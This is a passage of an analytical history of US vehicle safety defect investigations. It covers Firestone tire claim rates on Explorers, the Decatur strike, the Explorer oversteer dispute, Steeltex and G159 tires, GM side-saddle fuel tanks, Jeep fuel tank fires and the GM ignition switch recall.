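Ford unintentionally set up a good experiment when, from 1995 to 1997, it fitted about half of its Explorers with Goodyear Wrangler RT/S tires of the same size and recommended pressure as the Firestone tires on the rest. There were about 2.4 million tires of each brand. By NHTSA's count, the Firestone tires on these Explorers led to 486 tread separation claims and the Goodyear tires to one.

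The vehicle, the tire pressure or careless owners seem unlikely to explain a gap that large. But the 486 claims include the recalled tires from Decatur, so the comparison overstates the case against the tires still in dispute. Claim rates for tires made from 1995 to 1997 give a better comparison for the disputed tires.

| Tire | Claims | Claims per million |
|---|---|---|
| Decatur ATX (already recalled) | 959 | 700.5 |
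| Wilson Wilderness AT, 16-inch | 35 | 63.8 |
| Wilson Wilderness AT, 15-inch | 71 | 62.1 |
| Joliette Wilderness AT, 16-inch | 13 | 28.1 |
| Joliette Wilderness AT, 15-inch | 7 | 10.7 |
| Worst rival, a Goodyear for large General Motors SUVs | 9 | 10.2 |
| Goodyear sold for the Explorer | 4 | 1.2 |

The Goodyear tire sold for the Explorer has four claims in the table because the table includes tires that owners bought as replacements or used on other vehicles.

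The weakest part of NHTSA's case was the 15-inch tire from Joliette, whose rate was almost the same as the worst rival's. But those tires were among the newest, and Joliette tires were the slowest to fail. On the cumulative hazard curves, which compare tires at the same age, even the worst rival was well below every unrecalled Firestone tire from Wilson and Joliette.

Ford's temperature tests suggested that heat was one reason for the gap, since heat ages the rubber between a tire's belts. At 75 miles per hour under the same load, the Goodyear ran cooler nearly flat, at 12 psi, than the Wilderness AT did at 36 psi.

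The disputed tires rarely failed. The 132 claims for those made before May 1998 amounted to about one claim per 27,000 tires, compared with one reported failure per 1,860 truck wheels in *Wheels*. The failures counted as significant because comparable tires had far fewer and because the rate was rising.

### SUVs and pickups

Firestone's tires also went on Ford Ranger and full-size pickups. NHTSA looked at what happened after a tread came off each kind of vehicle.

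| | SUVs | Pickups |
|---|---|---|
| Tread separation claims | 2,542 | 959 |
| Crashes per 100 claims | 9.6 | 2.3 |
| Fatal crashes per 100 claims | 2.2 | 0.1 |
| Fatal crashes per million tires, if 200 per million lead to claims | 4.4 | 0.2 |

The last row multiplies the claim rate by the share of claims that involved a fatal crash. At the same claim rate, a tire on an SUV was about 22 times as likely to be involved in a death as a tire on a pickup. The main reason is that SUVs rolled over more often in crashes. About two-thirds of the SUV crashes in Firestone's files involved a rollover, compared with 23 percent of the pickup crashes.

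Only one of the 959 pickup claims involved a fatal crash, so the 0.1 percent figure is rough. Allowing for chance, the true share could have been as high as 0.6 percent, which is still about a quarter of the share for SUVs.

The claim rate was lower on pickups too. Firestone said that claims were eight times as common on Explorers as on Rangers. Ford replied that most of the Rangers had gone to northern states, where heat does less damage. NHTSA accepted that the difference was real, because the Explorer was heavier and Ford recommended a lower tire pressure for it, especially in the rear.

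The agency admitted that the Ranger's record was a possible cause for concern, since its ATX tires had a higher claim rate than almost any rival, but it left pickups out anyway. Identical tires from the same mold could therefore be legally defective on an Explorer but not on a Ranger, because under the statute a defect matters only if it creates an unreasonable risk, and the risk depended on the vehicle.

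### The May 1998 cut-off

In March and April 1998 Firestone thickened the wedge and changed its rubber in these tires and in more than 100 other models, describing this as part of its "continuous improvement". The change made the wedge comparable to those in rival tires. NHTSA treated May 1998 as the date by which all the plants had made the change.

By March 2001 the tires with the new wedge had produced only nine claims, though the crashes involved had killed three people. The low number of claims proved little, because even the oldest of these tires had been in use for less than three years, and the earlier version rarely failed before then. The shearography results were more encouraging. Very few of the newer tires had progressed beyond the early stages of separation, though they had also had less time to separate than most of the rival tires in the test.

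NHTSA decided it could not prove a defect in the newer tires and promised to keep monitoring them. Leaving the improved tires out of the 1978 Firestone 500 recall had been a mistake, but the risk was smaller this time because Ford was already replacing every Wilderness AT tire on its own vehicles.

While NHTSA was preparing its decision, Firestone's chief executive, John Lampe, complained that the agency had not shared its analysis in any meaningful way, as FleetOwner's *BS/FS chief says hold off on Wildreness AT recall* reported. The company did not fight the decision for long. Vehicle Safety Recalls' *Bridgestone Americas Tire Operations Recalls Reported in 2001* lists an October 15 recall of 2.8 million Firestone tires for tread separation, eleven days after the initial decision. NHTSA's claim rates imply that Firestone had made about 3.5 million of the older tires, and the difference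 may be the tires on pickups.

### What a claim leaves out

Not every tire failure leads to a claim, because a driver who loses a tread, steers safely to the shoulder and buys a new tire has no reason to file one. Govindjee's report described the failure rates only as "fractions of a percent". Barry's Tire Tech guessed from experience that between 0.25 and 0.5 percent of the tires had failed, or 2,500 to 5,000 per million. Even the low end of that guess is about two and a half times the claim rate for Decatur's ATX tires.

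Claims can still show which tire is worse if a similar share of each tire's failures leads to a claim. That was probably true of Firestone and Goodyear tires on the same Explorers. Rival companies also counted some claims that Firestone would have rejected because they lacked a complete identification code, which if anything made Firestone look better. The assumption fails when news about one brand prompts more claims. It may also fail between SUVs and pickups if tire failures cause crashes more often in one than in the other, because a crash is likely to lead to a claim.

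This problem does not affect the estimate of fatal crashes per tire. If claims miss half of all failures, the failure rate is twice the claim rate, but the share of failures that kill someone is half the share calculated from claims, so the two errors cancel out.

### Why the death counts differ

Published counts of the deaths range from 74 to 271. They were taken at different times and cover different tires.

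| Deaths | Date of count | What it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 119 | October 2000 | Reports to NHTSA about the recalled tires | ABC News |
| 74 | March 2001 | Tread separation claims to Firestone, recalled and similar tires | NHTSA |
| 203 or more | Mid-2001 | American deaths involving Explorers | FleetOwner |
| 192 | September 2001 | Reports from all sources of tread separation in recalled and similar tires | NHTSA |
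| 271 | By 2002 | All the Firestone tires under investigation | NBER |

ABC News' *Firestone Tire Death Toll Rises* reported the October 2000 death toll, which had risen by 18 since NHTSA's previous report. Firestone's own count was much lower because it included only deaths that led to claims against the company. The count of 192 is lower than the earlier 203 because NHTSA included only the tires it could identify, and many complaints did not give the model, size or plant.

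The largest figure, 271 deaths, covers the widest group, the tens of millions of ATX and Wilderness tires that NHTSA was investigating. NBER's *Labor Dispute Caused Poor Quality Products* (2003) seems to date this figure to September 2000, but that can't be right, since the agency's count a month later was 119. Popular accounts also give a total of 238, which is probably an intermediate figure from the same running count.

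These figures count deaths in crashes that someone linked to a tire, which the tire may not have caused. They also leave out most of the harm abroad. Ford had reports of 14 deaths in the Middle East, where its replacement program covered 6,755 Explorers, and 31 in Venezuela, Colombia and Ecuador. The Middle East rate, about one death for every 480 vehicles, is far worse than anything in the American figures, although Saudi heat and speeds were also more extreme.

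### Firestone's four factors

In December 2000, Firestone blamed the failures of the recalled tires on the shoulder pockets, low inflation pressure, the Explorer's load, and poor adhesion between the belts in tires from Decatur. The company argued that a tire was defective only if all of these factors were present, and that some were missing from the tires it had not recalled.

Firestone's own recall in August 2000 undermined this argument because it covered ATX tires from every plant, including Wilson and Joliette. The company had therefore already accepted that a tire could be defective without coming from Decatur. NHTSA also found the same pocket cracks in many of the unrecalled tires. Although Decatur tires started out with much weaker adhesion, the adhesion of Wilson and Joliette tires from hot states had fallen to the same level after three or four years.

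Govindjee's work supported parts of the company's case. In the model, vehicle load contributed more to the cracks than pressure or speed did, and the hot climate seemed to matter more than how people used their tires. Govindjee could not show that Decatur's different way of processing rubber had caused its higher failure rate. The former tire engineer behind Barry's Tire Tech thinks the report played down this possibility, because the tests did find weaker rubber in Decatur tires.

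### The labor dispute at Decatur

The Princeton economists Alan Krueger and Alexandre Mas looked for the answer in the plant's labor relations. In 1994 Firestone demanded that workers at Decatur move from 8-hour to 12-hour shifts that alternated between day and night, and it wanted to run the plant seven days a week. The union went on strike, and the company hired replacements at 30 percent less than the union rate. By May 1995, when the union offered to return unconditionally, the plant employed 1,048 replacement workers and 371 workers who had crossed the picket line. The two sides did not settle until December 1996.

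In *Strikes, Scabs and Tread Separations*, Krueger and Mas (2004) used two sets of data on tire failures, sorted by plant, year of manufacture and age. They tested whether tires that Decatur made during the dispute failed more often than tires of the same age that it made before or after, or that came from other plants. Four years after manufacture, the Decatur tires from the dispute were about 15 times as likely to have led to a claim as those from other plants. Princeton University noted that Decatur also did worse than a plant that had a strike but did not bring in replacement workers.

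Monthly figures show that defects were most common in tires made around the time the company demanded concessions, before the strike began, and again in late 1995 and early 1996, when strikers and replacements were working side by side. This timing doesn't fit well with the explanation that inexperienced workers made the bad tires. The economists think that workers who felt badly treated took less care.

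Explorers carried tires from all the plants at the same pressure, so neither the vehicle nor the pressure can explain why Decatur's tires were worse. A permanent difference in how Decatur mixed rubber would not have made its tires worse only during the labor dispute. Firestone's own laboratory tests showed the same pattern when load, speed, pressure and temperature were the same for every tire.

Barry's Tire Tech questions the labor explanation because the Wilderness AT went into production at Decatur only in 1996 and its failure curve looked like the ATX's. But the labor dispute lasted through that year. The plant's Wilderness tires from 1996 and 1997 had 253.5 claims per million, compared with 700.5 for its ATX tires from 1995 to 1997, though the ATX tires had been in use longer. A bigger limitation is that only one plant had this kind of dispute, so something else that changed there at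 the same time could have contributed. According to Quality Magazine's *Firestone Revisited*, Firestone blamed "certain manufacturing factors" at Decatur but denied that labor strife was one of them.

Krueger and Mas estimated that the extra defects caused more than 40 deaths, and that the number would probably have more than doubled without the recall. Even if they are right, the labor dispute explains only why Decatur was the worst plant. Wilson had no strike, but its Wilderness AT tires had about 50 times the claim rate of the Goodyear tires.

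### Firestone's case against the Explorer

On May 31, 2001, nine days after Ford announced that it would replace the rest of Firestone's tires, Firestone asked NHTSA to investigate how the Explorer handled after a rear tire lost its tread. *Ford Explorer Recall*, a page on the law firm website Ford Explorer Rollover Lawyer, reproduces the agency's long reply.

The dispute was about understeer and oversteer. A vehicle that understeers turns less sharply than its driver intends as cornering forces rise, and one that oversteers turns more sharply, so the rear can swing out and the vehicle can spin. Engineers normally design cars to understeer because most drivers find it easier to handle. Dennis Guenther, a consultant to Firestone, drove Explorers and other SUVs around a 200-foot circle at slowly rising speeds, with four good tires and then with a left rear tire that had lost its tread. The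 two-wheel-drive Explorers from 1995 onward switched to oversteer in most conditions, while the Chevrolet Blazer and Jeep Cherokee did not. In a film of a related test at 40 miles per hour, the Explorer spun out and the other two stayed stable.

NHTSA accepted Guenther's measurements but not the choice of vehicles. Ford had tested 25 SUVs with the tread missing from a rear tire, and 20 of them oversteered. Ten of the non-Explorers that oversteered in either company's tests performed worse than the average Explorer. The agency also objected to the film because the driver had turned each steering wheel by a similar angle, which put the Explorer into a much tighter turn than the others, and had been told not to correct the skid.

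Other evidence supported this. The driver in a similar test, filmed for lawyers suing Ford, told CBS News that many SUVs oversteer after losing a tread. In Firestone's claims, 9.6 percent of tread separations on Explorers led to a crash, compared with 11.3 percent on other compact SUVs.

The same claims look worse for the Explorer if one counts only fatal crashes. Of its tread separations, 2.3 percent were followed by a fatal crash, compared with 0.7 percent for other compact SUVs, but the second figure comes from a single crash. In NHTSA's complaint file the shares were almost equal, at 3.6 and 3.5 percent. Firestone also listed 16 crashes, with 17 deaths, in which Explorers had lost treads from other companies' tires, but it gave no rate to compare with other vehicles.

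On February 12, 2002, NHTSA refused to open an investigation into the Ford Explorer. Its administrator, Jeffrey Runge, said the data did not support the claim that Explorers stood out from other SUVs, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Safety Agency Won't Probe Explorer*.

The decision was a reasonable answer to Firestone's question, though much of the evidence came from Ford. Like Ford's comparison of the Pinto with other small cars, however, it could not show whether the whole class of vehicles was dangerous. NHTSA acknowledged that an oversteering vehicle could be "very difficult to control" at high speed. Firestone would still have had to recall its tires, because the agency's rules make the tire maker responsible for tire defects regardless of how the vehicle behaves after a tire fails.

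### Steeltex: deaths without a high failure rate

The same method led NHTSA not to seek a recall of Firestone's Steeltex tires. Most of the company's light truck tires had that name, and they went on vans, pickups, ambulances and motor homes. Firestone had made more than 40 million of them since 1990. NHTSA opened an investigation in September 2000 and closed it in April 2002 because failure rates were low. By then, it knew of 872 complaints and 39 crashes, with 40 injuries and eight deaths, compared with four known deaths when it opened the ATX case.

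A California law firm, Lisoni & Lisoni, petitioned NHTSA to reopen the case. The agency refused in 2003 and again after two further petitions in 2004. By the time of NHTSA's *Denial of Tire Defect Petitions*, the count was 1,451 complaints of failures and six deaths. The death count had fallen, evidently because the agency no longer included tires for the Ford Excursion, a very large SUV. Firestone had recalled about 487,000 of those tires in February 2004.

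The remaining tires did not stand out from competing tires. For every size of Steeltex, at least two competitors had higher rates of property damage claims. The rate of injury claims was above the industry average, but the rate of fatal claims was among the lowest. An independent expert examined 89 failed tires that the agency had picked at random and found many different kinds of damage, much of it from road hazards, bad repairs and underinflation, whereas Wilderness AT tires had failed in one characteristic way.

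NHTSA did not decide on the claim rate alone, writing that "no one factual consideration was dispositive." Still, the outcome would probably have been different if Steeltex tires had failed 50 times as often as their rivals. Motor homes and ambulances run close to the maximum load their tires can carry. As with SUVs, if every maker's tires were inadequate for that work, the comparison would make Steeltex look normal.

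### Goodyear G159: a high rate that nobody could see

Goodyear made the G159, a truck tire also used on large motor homes, from 1996 to 2003. It did not recall the tire until 2022, when NHTSA's *Consumer Alert* reported that the agency had found a high failure rate on motor homes compared with similar tires. The recall covered more than 170,000 tires, far fewer than the 40 million Steeltex tires.

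NHTSA opened the case after receiving claims and complaints from private lawsuits over deaths and injuries. As with Firestone in the 1990s, both sides in the lawsuits had the evidence years before the government did. By 2022 Goodyear had not made the G159 for 19 years, and most of the tires must have worn out or failed long before. The agency still warned owners to check their spares, and Goodyear offered $500 for any G159 that had never been on a motor home.

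## Three later cases: General Motors pickups, Jeep fuel tanks and General Motors ignition switches

Most of the G159 tires were no longer in use when Goodyear recalled them. Owners also fared worse in three larger cases than in the Pinto case, although each was eventually linked to more deaths than the 27 in NHTSA's Pinto report. The government dropped its case against General Motors (GM) pickups in return for safety programs. Chrysler recalled some Jeeps, but only to fit a trailer hitch. In 2014, GM recalled cars with a faulty ignition switch, about nine years after its engineers began meeting about the problem.

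### GM pickups with tanks outside the frame

In the 1960s, American pickups carried their gasoline inside the cab. When the three big carmakers looked for a safer place in the early 1970s, GM chose the outside of the frame rails, the two steel beams that run the length of a truck. A car that struck the truck from the side could hit the tank before the frame. Chrysler's engineers rejected that position as "a very questionable area" because of new federal rules on side impacts, according to the Center for Auto Safety's *GM Side Saddle Gas Tank Fires*. GM mounted tanks there on full-size pickups from the 1973 model year to 1987, and on some versions until 1991.

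The Center and Public Citizen petitioned for a recall, and NHTSA opened an engineering analysis in December 1992. In April 1993, the agency asked GM to recall the trucks, and GM refused. On October 17, 1994, Transportation Secretary Federico Peña announced an initial decision that the trucks had a safety-related defect. Peña said about 150 people had died in side-impact fires after crashes they could otherwise have survived, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Government Takes Aim at GM Pickups* (1994).

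NHTSA's *General Motors Pickup Truck Defect Investigation; Public Proceeding Scheduled* (1994) compared GM's trucks with full-size Ford and Dodge pickups by deaths per million registered vehicle-years in side impacts from 1979 to 1993. It first counted every death in a crash with a fire, then only those for which FARS gave fire as the "most harmful event", the part of the crash that did the worst damage.

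| Deaths in side impacts | GM rate compared with Ford | GM rate compared with Dodge |
|---|---|---|
| Any fire in the crash | 2.8 times | 2.5 times |
| Fire as the most harmful event | 3.4 times | 6.1 times |

The gap between the GM and Ford trucks was far wider than the one between the Pinto and other small cars, where the Pinto's rate of deaths in rear-end fires was 22 percent higher. NHTSA expected about five more deaths and three or four more nonfatal burn injuries in 1994 than if the GM trucks had performed like Fords.

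These figures are consistent with Peña's total of 150 deaths over 21 years, or about seven a year. If fire killed people in GM trucks at 3.4 times the Ford rate, five extra deaths a year imply about seven in all. By the same ratio, roughly 105 of the 150 people would have lived if the GM trucks had done as well as Ford's.

GM answered that the two makes performed alike and that the difference lay in who drove them and how. NHTSA's best reply was that the rate of deaths from side-impact fires dropped steeply after GM moved the tanks inside the frame for the 1988 model year. New trucks differ from old ones in other ways too, but it seems unlikely that GM's customers became so much more careful in a single model year.

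NHTSA also found that fatal fires in GM trucks generally followed less violent crashes than those in Ford trucks did. It had no such evidence about the Pinto.

### Could a truck that met the standard be defective?

NHTSA found no evidence that the trucks had failed Standard 301 when new. GM argued that a truck that met the standard could not have a defective fuel system. This argument has little support in law, and the Pintos that Ford recalled in 1978 had not violated a rear-impact standard either.

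Standard 301 sets a minimum, and its side test was mild, using a flat barrier moving at 20 miles per hour. In the government's test, a Chevrolet Caprice hit the trucks at 50 miles per hour, aimed at the tank. At equal weight, a vehicle moving at 50 miles per hour has more than six times the energy of one moving at 20. The GM trucks leaked, while rival trucks did not, and the crash dummies' readings indicated that people could have survived the impact.

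GM's argument about fairness was stronger. Nobody had told its designers in 1973 that their trucks would have to withstand being hit by a Caprice at 50 mph. NHTSA answered that GM had known then that the fuel tank's position was riskier than other feasible ones, and had learned more about the risk during the 15 years it built the trucks.

A judge would have considered all of this from scratch. According to WardsAuto, the Justice Department advised Peña that the government could not win, and GM had lined up about six former heads of NHTSA to speak against the recall. GM had already sued Peña's department in November.

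On December 2, four days before the public meeting on the finding, Peña and GM settled. Ford had also settled just before its 1978 hearing, but it had agreed to repair the cars. Under the final agreement, printed in NHTSA's *General Motors Pickup Truck Defect Investigation* (1995), the department closed the case, vacated its initial decision and promised not to seek a recall unless new information turned up. GM admitted nothing and committed about $51 million.

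| Program | GM's commitment |
|---|---|
| Public education, mainly on drunk driving and seat belts | $11.9 million |
| Vehicle fire research | $10 million |
| Child safety seats | $8 million |
| Crash test dummies | $6.5 million |
| Burn and trauma research | $5 million |
| Computer modeling of injuries | $5 million |
| Research on impaired drivers | $5 million |

GM also promised to support a tougher Standard 301, which NHTSA proposed in 2000. None of the money went into the trucks already on the road.

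A rough calculation shows why the deal was attractive. If a repair had cost $100 a truck and 5.8 million trucks were still in use, a recall would have cost $580 million. If it had prevented all five extra deaths in the first year, and the number prevented each year had fallen to zero over ten years as the trucks wore out, it would have saved about 25 lives at $23 million each. The department then valued a life at around $2.5 million, and child seats and seat belt campaigns could plausibly save lives for less. But the child seats mostly protected people other than those driving the trucks.

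Owners did little better in private suits. According to The Auto Channel's *Settlement in GM Side-Mounted Gas Tank Law Suit* (1996), a Louisiana judge approved a class settlement that gave as many as 5.8 million of them coupons worth $1,000 toward GM products. The coupons lost value with time or on transfer. Kennerly Digges, a former NHTSA research official, used $1 million from the class-action lawyers to design a replacement tank that fitted inside the frame. Public Citizen reported that the tank had undergone the same 50-mile-per-hour Caprice test as the trucks.

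### How many people died in Jeep fires?

In October 2009 the Center for Auto Safety asked NHTSA to recall the 1993 to 2004 Jeep Grand Cherokee. Like the Pinto, the Jeep had its fuel tank behind the rear axle, and the tank was plastic and hung below the bumper. The Center cited 254 deaths in fires. *ODI Resume* (2010) describes NHTSA's first review of the same database, which reduced that count to 13, though later counts were higher.

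| Deaths | What the count includes |
|---|---|
| 2,988 | All Grand Cherokee occupants killed in crashes since 1992 |
| 254 | Those in crashes with any fire, 1992 to 2008 |
| 55 | Those in crashes where fire was the most harmful event |
| 13 | Those in crashes where fire was the most harmful event and the Jeep was hit from behind |
| 48 | Those in rear impacts with any fire, through 2010 |
| 75 | Deaths in rear-impact fires known by June 2013, from all sources, with the Jeep Cherokee and Liberty added |

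The increase from 13 to 48 came mostly from a change in definition. The count of 254 included head-on crashes and rollovers, which made it too broad. The count of 13 was probably too narrow because it depended on how officials coded the cause of each death.

NHTSA granted the petition in August 2010, although the early-warning reports that manufacturers have filed since the TREAD Act showed nothing unusual about the Grand Cherokee. By June 2012 the agency had compared it with the Chevrolet Blazer, Ford Explorer and Toyota 4Runner. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2012) reports that tank failures and fires after rear impacts were more common in the Jeep. The agency added the Cherokee and the Liberty to the investigation, which then covered about 5.1 million vehicles. On June 3, 2013, it asked Chrysler to recall the Grand Cherokee and the Liberty.

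### Chrysler's rate and its critics' rate

Chrysler at first refused NHTSA's request to recall the Jeeps. Its *White Paper on NHTSA's Recall Request* (2013) put the crashes at less than one for every million years of vehicle operation. The company calculated that more than five million vehicles had been on the road for over 50 million vehicle-years.

That total seems to include the Cherokee. With the Cherokee's crashes included too, the 56 fatal fires NHTSA counted come to about 1.1 per million vehicle-years, and the 75 deaths to about 1.5. The Pinto's rate was 2.74 deaths per million.

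In its *CAS Letter to NHTSA Administrator David Strickland re* (2013), the Center for Auto Safety accepted Chrysler's rate of one death per million vehicle-years for the sake of argument and drew the opposite conclusion. Among five million Jeeps, that rate meant five deaths a year, or sixty over a 12-year life. This assumed that no Jeep left the road early, but sixty was not too high, since NHTSA already knew of 75 deaths.

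Whether one death per million is a high rate depends on the vehicles used for comparison, and NHTSA and Chrysler chose different ones. NHTSA used compact and midsize sport utility vehicles of the same years. Chrysler ranked cars and SUVs from model years 1984 to 2005 by their rate of fatal rear impacts with fire. It found that 24 models had higher rates than the Liberty and 54 had higher rates than the Grand Cherokee. Many of them were small sports cars such as the Toyota MR2 and the Mazda RX-7.

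The Center for Auto Safety's *White Paper on Concerns With Chrysler Recall of the Jeep Grand Cherokee* (2013) objected that Chrysler had counted deaths from impact along with deaths from fire. An impact is much more likely to be fatal in a 2,300-pound MR2 than in a 4,100-pound Jeep. The Center checked 31 of the models and found that 11 had no crashes in which fire was the most harmful event. Only the 1994 to 2004 Ford Mustang had a rate comparable to the Jeeps'.

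Rare models can also have extreme rates by chance. If 100 equally safe models each had a true rate of one fatal fire per two million vehicle-years, and each had accumulated only 500,000 vehicle-years, about 22 of them would have had at least one fatal fire. Their recorded rates would be two per million or more, at least four times the true rate. A long list of models with higher rates than the Jeep is therefore weak evidence that the Jeep was ordinary.

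In 2011 Chrysler gave NHTSA a slide titled *The 1993-2004 Jeep Grand Cherokee vehicles have rates of fatal rear impacts*, on crashes where fire was the most harmful event. It lists 12 for the Grand Cherokee and between one and five for each of the other vehicles. Chrysler called the rates comparable, but the Center read Chrysler's figures from that year as showing that the Jeep was over 20 times as likely as the Explorer to have such a crash.

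Apart from the Jeep, the worst vehicle on the Center's copy of Chrysler's chart was the Honda Passport, which had a tiny fleet and one crash, which the Center found was a head-on collision. The Center itself misstated the Jeep's rate as 4.4 per hundred thousand vehicle-years. With 12 crashes among three million vehicles, it must have been 4.4 per ten million.

The factor of 20 is uncertain too. At that ratio, the Explorer would have had about one crash per 45 million vehicle-years, so the figure is probably based on a single Explorer crash. Allowing for chance, the Jeep's true rate could have been only about three times the Explorer's, which is still a large difference between two vehicles that people bought for the same purpose.

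Chrysler also compared fires per rear impact instead of per vehicle-year. In a statement that Digital Dealer published, the company said it had studied more than 21,000 rear impacts and found fires no more common in the Grand Cherokee than in comparable vehicles. Most rear impacts are too mild to damage any fuel tank, and Chrysler called the fires "extremely rare", so a sample of that size could easily miss a doubled risk.

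### Were the crashes too violent?

Chrysler also argued that nearly all the fatal crashes were so violent that no reasonable tank would have held. In one, a tractor-trailer going 65 miles per hour hit a stationary Grand Cherokee. The company estimated that 78 percent of the Grand Cherokee crashes involved more energy than the current Standard 301 test, which was much harder than the one the Jeeps had to pass.

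The Center replied that Chrysler had measured the energy of the striking vehicle, but the relevant measure was how much energy the struck vehicle absorbs and where. Most cars' bumpers would slide under the Jeep's and hit the tank directly, whereas the old federal test spread the blow across a flat plate. In tests for the Center, a Grand Cherokee's tank ruptured when a Ford Taurus hit it at 40 miles per hour. An Explorer with its tank ahead of the axle did not leak when a Taurus hit it at 75.

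The Center overreached in claiming that every victim had survived the impact and died by fire, since it had itself counted fire as the most harmful event in only 21 of 39 fatal fire crashes. But by Chrysler's count, 78 percent of crashes involved more energy than new vehicles had to withstand, which leaves 22 percent that did not. NHTSA concentrated on crashes like these. It accepted that peer vehicles did about as badly as the Jeeps in the most violent collisions, but it found a significant number of fires and leaks at low and moderate speeds, especially in the Liberty.

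### The trailer hitch

On June 10, a week after the recall request, Chrysler's chief executive, Sergio Marchionne, met two government officials, according to a letter from the plaintiffs' law firm Butler Wooten (2015). On June 18 the company agreed to a recall. Chrysler (2013) denied that there was a defect, as Ford had in 1978, and called the work an opportunity for incremental improvement in low-speed impacts. Dealers would fit a free trailer hitch to any 1993 to 1998 Grand Cherokee or 2002 to 2007 Liberty without one. The company had built about 2.49 million of these vehicles and thought 1.56 million were still in use. For 1999 to 2004 Grand Cherokees, dealers would only inspect hitches made by other companies.

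The idea had some basis in the data, because Jeeps with factory hitches seemed to be underrepresented among the tank failures. NHTSA doubted Chrysler's evidence and took the unusual step of testing the remedy itself, as NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2014) describes. Its engineers re-created real crashes:

- A Cadillac hit the back of an older Grand Cherokee at 35 miles per hour. Without a hitch, the fuel system leaked in two tests out of three. With a hitch, it did not leak in either of two tests.
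- A Dodge Neon hit a Liberty at 40 miles per hour. The tank ruptured without a hitch and held with one.
- A large pickup had punctured a Liberty's tank in a real crash by striking a draw bar, the removable part that connects to a trailer. Without the draw bar, the same impact broke neither the hitch nor the tank.

There were only eight tests, all at the low and moderate speeds at which Chrysler expected the hitch to work. The Center pointed out that the hitch extended about an inch below the bumper and left about seven inches of the tank exposed. Chrysler's own former head of vehicle engineering had testified that the towing package did not protect the tank. The Center had asked NHTSA to put a hitch-equipped Jeep through the current Standard 301 test, but NHTSA never did.

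The recall was also slow. The Center for Auto Safety (2014) wrote that a year after Chrysler agreed to it, the company had not repaired any Jeeps and at least four more people had died in Jeep fires. Repairs began that August. NHTSA's deputy administrator soon complained of a "woeful" 3 percent repair rate, according to Auto Remarketing's *Chrysler Responds to NHTSA Demand to Enhance Recall*. The rate eventually reached 35.85 percent, according to *NHTSA Recall #13V252000*, a page that reproduces the agency's data. That is about 560,000 of 1.56 million vehicles, though owners must have scrapped many of the rest.

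### The Walden verdict

In November 2014 NHTSA closed its case and cleared the 1999 to 2004 Grand Cherokee and the Cherokee, because their records did not show an unreasonable risk compared with similar vehicles. Five months later, a Georgia jury ordered Chrysler, by then part of Fiat Chrysler, to pay $150 million for the death of Remington Walden. The four-year-old had burned to death in 2012 after a pickup rear-ended the 1999 Grand Cherokee he was riding in. Autoblog (2015) reported that the jurors put 99 percent of the fault on the carmaker and 1 percent on the pickup's driver. They did not see the rear-impact data NHTSA had relied on.

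The verdict does not show that NHTSA was wrong, because the jury decided whether Chrysler had been reckless about this tank and had failed to warn this family, while the agency had examined whether the model burned more often than its peers. The pickup's speed was disputed, as speed had been in the Pinto trials. Chrysler put it at 65.8 miles per hour, but the Center noted that the police report gave no speed.

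The judge cut the award to $40 million in July 2015 (Siegel, 2015, *Landmark $150M Jeep Fuel Tank Verdict Slashed By Judge*). That same month, federal regulators fined Fiat Chrysler $105 million. Siegel tied the fine to the Jeeps, but it covered the company's handling of 23 recalls. Georgia's highest court upheld the $40 million judgment in 2018 (Associated Press, *Georgia court rules against Fiat Chrysler in Jeep fire case*).

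### How a switch disabled the airbags

The Jeep investigators knew from the start which failure to count. With the GM ignition switch, nobody at NHTSA did.

GM's specification required a twisting force of at least 10 newton-centimeters to turn the key out of the Run position. The switches in the Chevrolet Cobalt, Saturn Ion and several other small cars needed less. A heavy key ring, a bump in the road or a driver's knee could turn the key to Accessory while the car was moving. The engine then stopped, the power steering failed and the airbags lost power, so they did not inflate if the car left the road and hit a tree.

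GM's engineers received reports of stalling and met about them by 2005, but they treated the problem as an inconvenience to customers and judged a fix too expensive and slow. A member of Congress later put the cost at 57 cents a switch. In 2006 the supplier began making a stronger switch, but GM gave it the same part number. Anyone who later compared Cobalts by model year could see that the newer ones did better, but had no record of a change to explain why.

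### NHTSA's decisions in 2007 and 2010

In September 2007 the head of the NHTSA division that screened complaints proposed an investigation of airbags that had not inflated in Cobalts and Ions. The proposal cited 29 complaints, four fatal crashes and 14 GM field reports. A review panel rejected it that November because it saw no trend that set the cars apart from similar models. The agency looked at the Cobalt's airbags again in 2010 and again decided not to investigate.

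NHTSA already had the explanation in its files. A Wisconsin state trooper's report on an October 2006 crash that killed two teenagers in a Cobalt noted that the key had apparently moved to Accessory before the impact and that the airbags had not inflated. But the agency's staff believed that airbags could still inflate for up to 60 seconds after an engine stalled. GM later said the airbags' reserve power lasted 150 milliseconds. According to a House staff report quoted in Safety Research & Strategies' *Senate Holds Hearings on NHTSA and House Releases Staff Report* (2014), NHTSA's investigators were "completely unaware" of the link between the key's position and the airbags until the 2014 recall.

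A peer comparison can miss even a deadly fault if it counts the failures that matter together with many more that do not. Airbags should stay folded in slow collisions and in many side and rear impacts, but some people complain when they do. The invented figures below are for two models with the same number of cars on the road.

| Crashes in which the airbags did not inflate | Ordinary model | Model with a bad switch | Ratio |
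|---|---|---|---|
| All crashes | 100 | 110 | 1.1 |
| Severe frontal crashes | 5 | 15 | 3 |
| Severe frontal crashes with the key out of Run | 1 | 11 | 11 |

The bad switch adds ten crashes in every row. In the top row they look like normal variation between models, while in the bottom row they are unmistakable. But an investigator who doesn't already suspect the switch has no reason to sort crashes by key position.

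The real data had similar complications. Drivers whose cars had stalled without crashing complained about stalling, so their reports did not add to the airbag count. Later Cobalts with the stronger switch lowered the rate for the model as a whole.

In June 2014, Reuters reported the results of a narrower search of FARS, for frontal crashes in which no front airbag had inflated and someone in the front seat had died. It counted 74 such deaths in the recalled GM cars. The Ion's rate of these crashes was about six times that of the Toyota Corolla, and the Cobalt's was about four times. Most of those records had been in FARS for years. GM disputed the count, and some of the crashes probably would not have set off a working airbag.

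### From 13 deaths to 124

Lance Cooper, a lawyer for the family of a woman who had died in a Cobalt, uncovered the defect by obtaining thousands of pages of GM documents and questioning the company's engineers under oath. In February 2014 GM recalled about 800,000 cars, and within two months it had expanded the recall to some 2.6 million.

GM first acknowledged 13 deaths. It counted only frontal collisions where the airbags failed to inflate, and only people whom those airbags would have protected. In the Wisconsin crash, it counted the girl in the front seat but not the one in the back. It also left out a driver whose engine cut out and whose car then spun, hit an oncoming vehicle and fell into a creek, because the airbag's failure to inflate did not cause the death.

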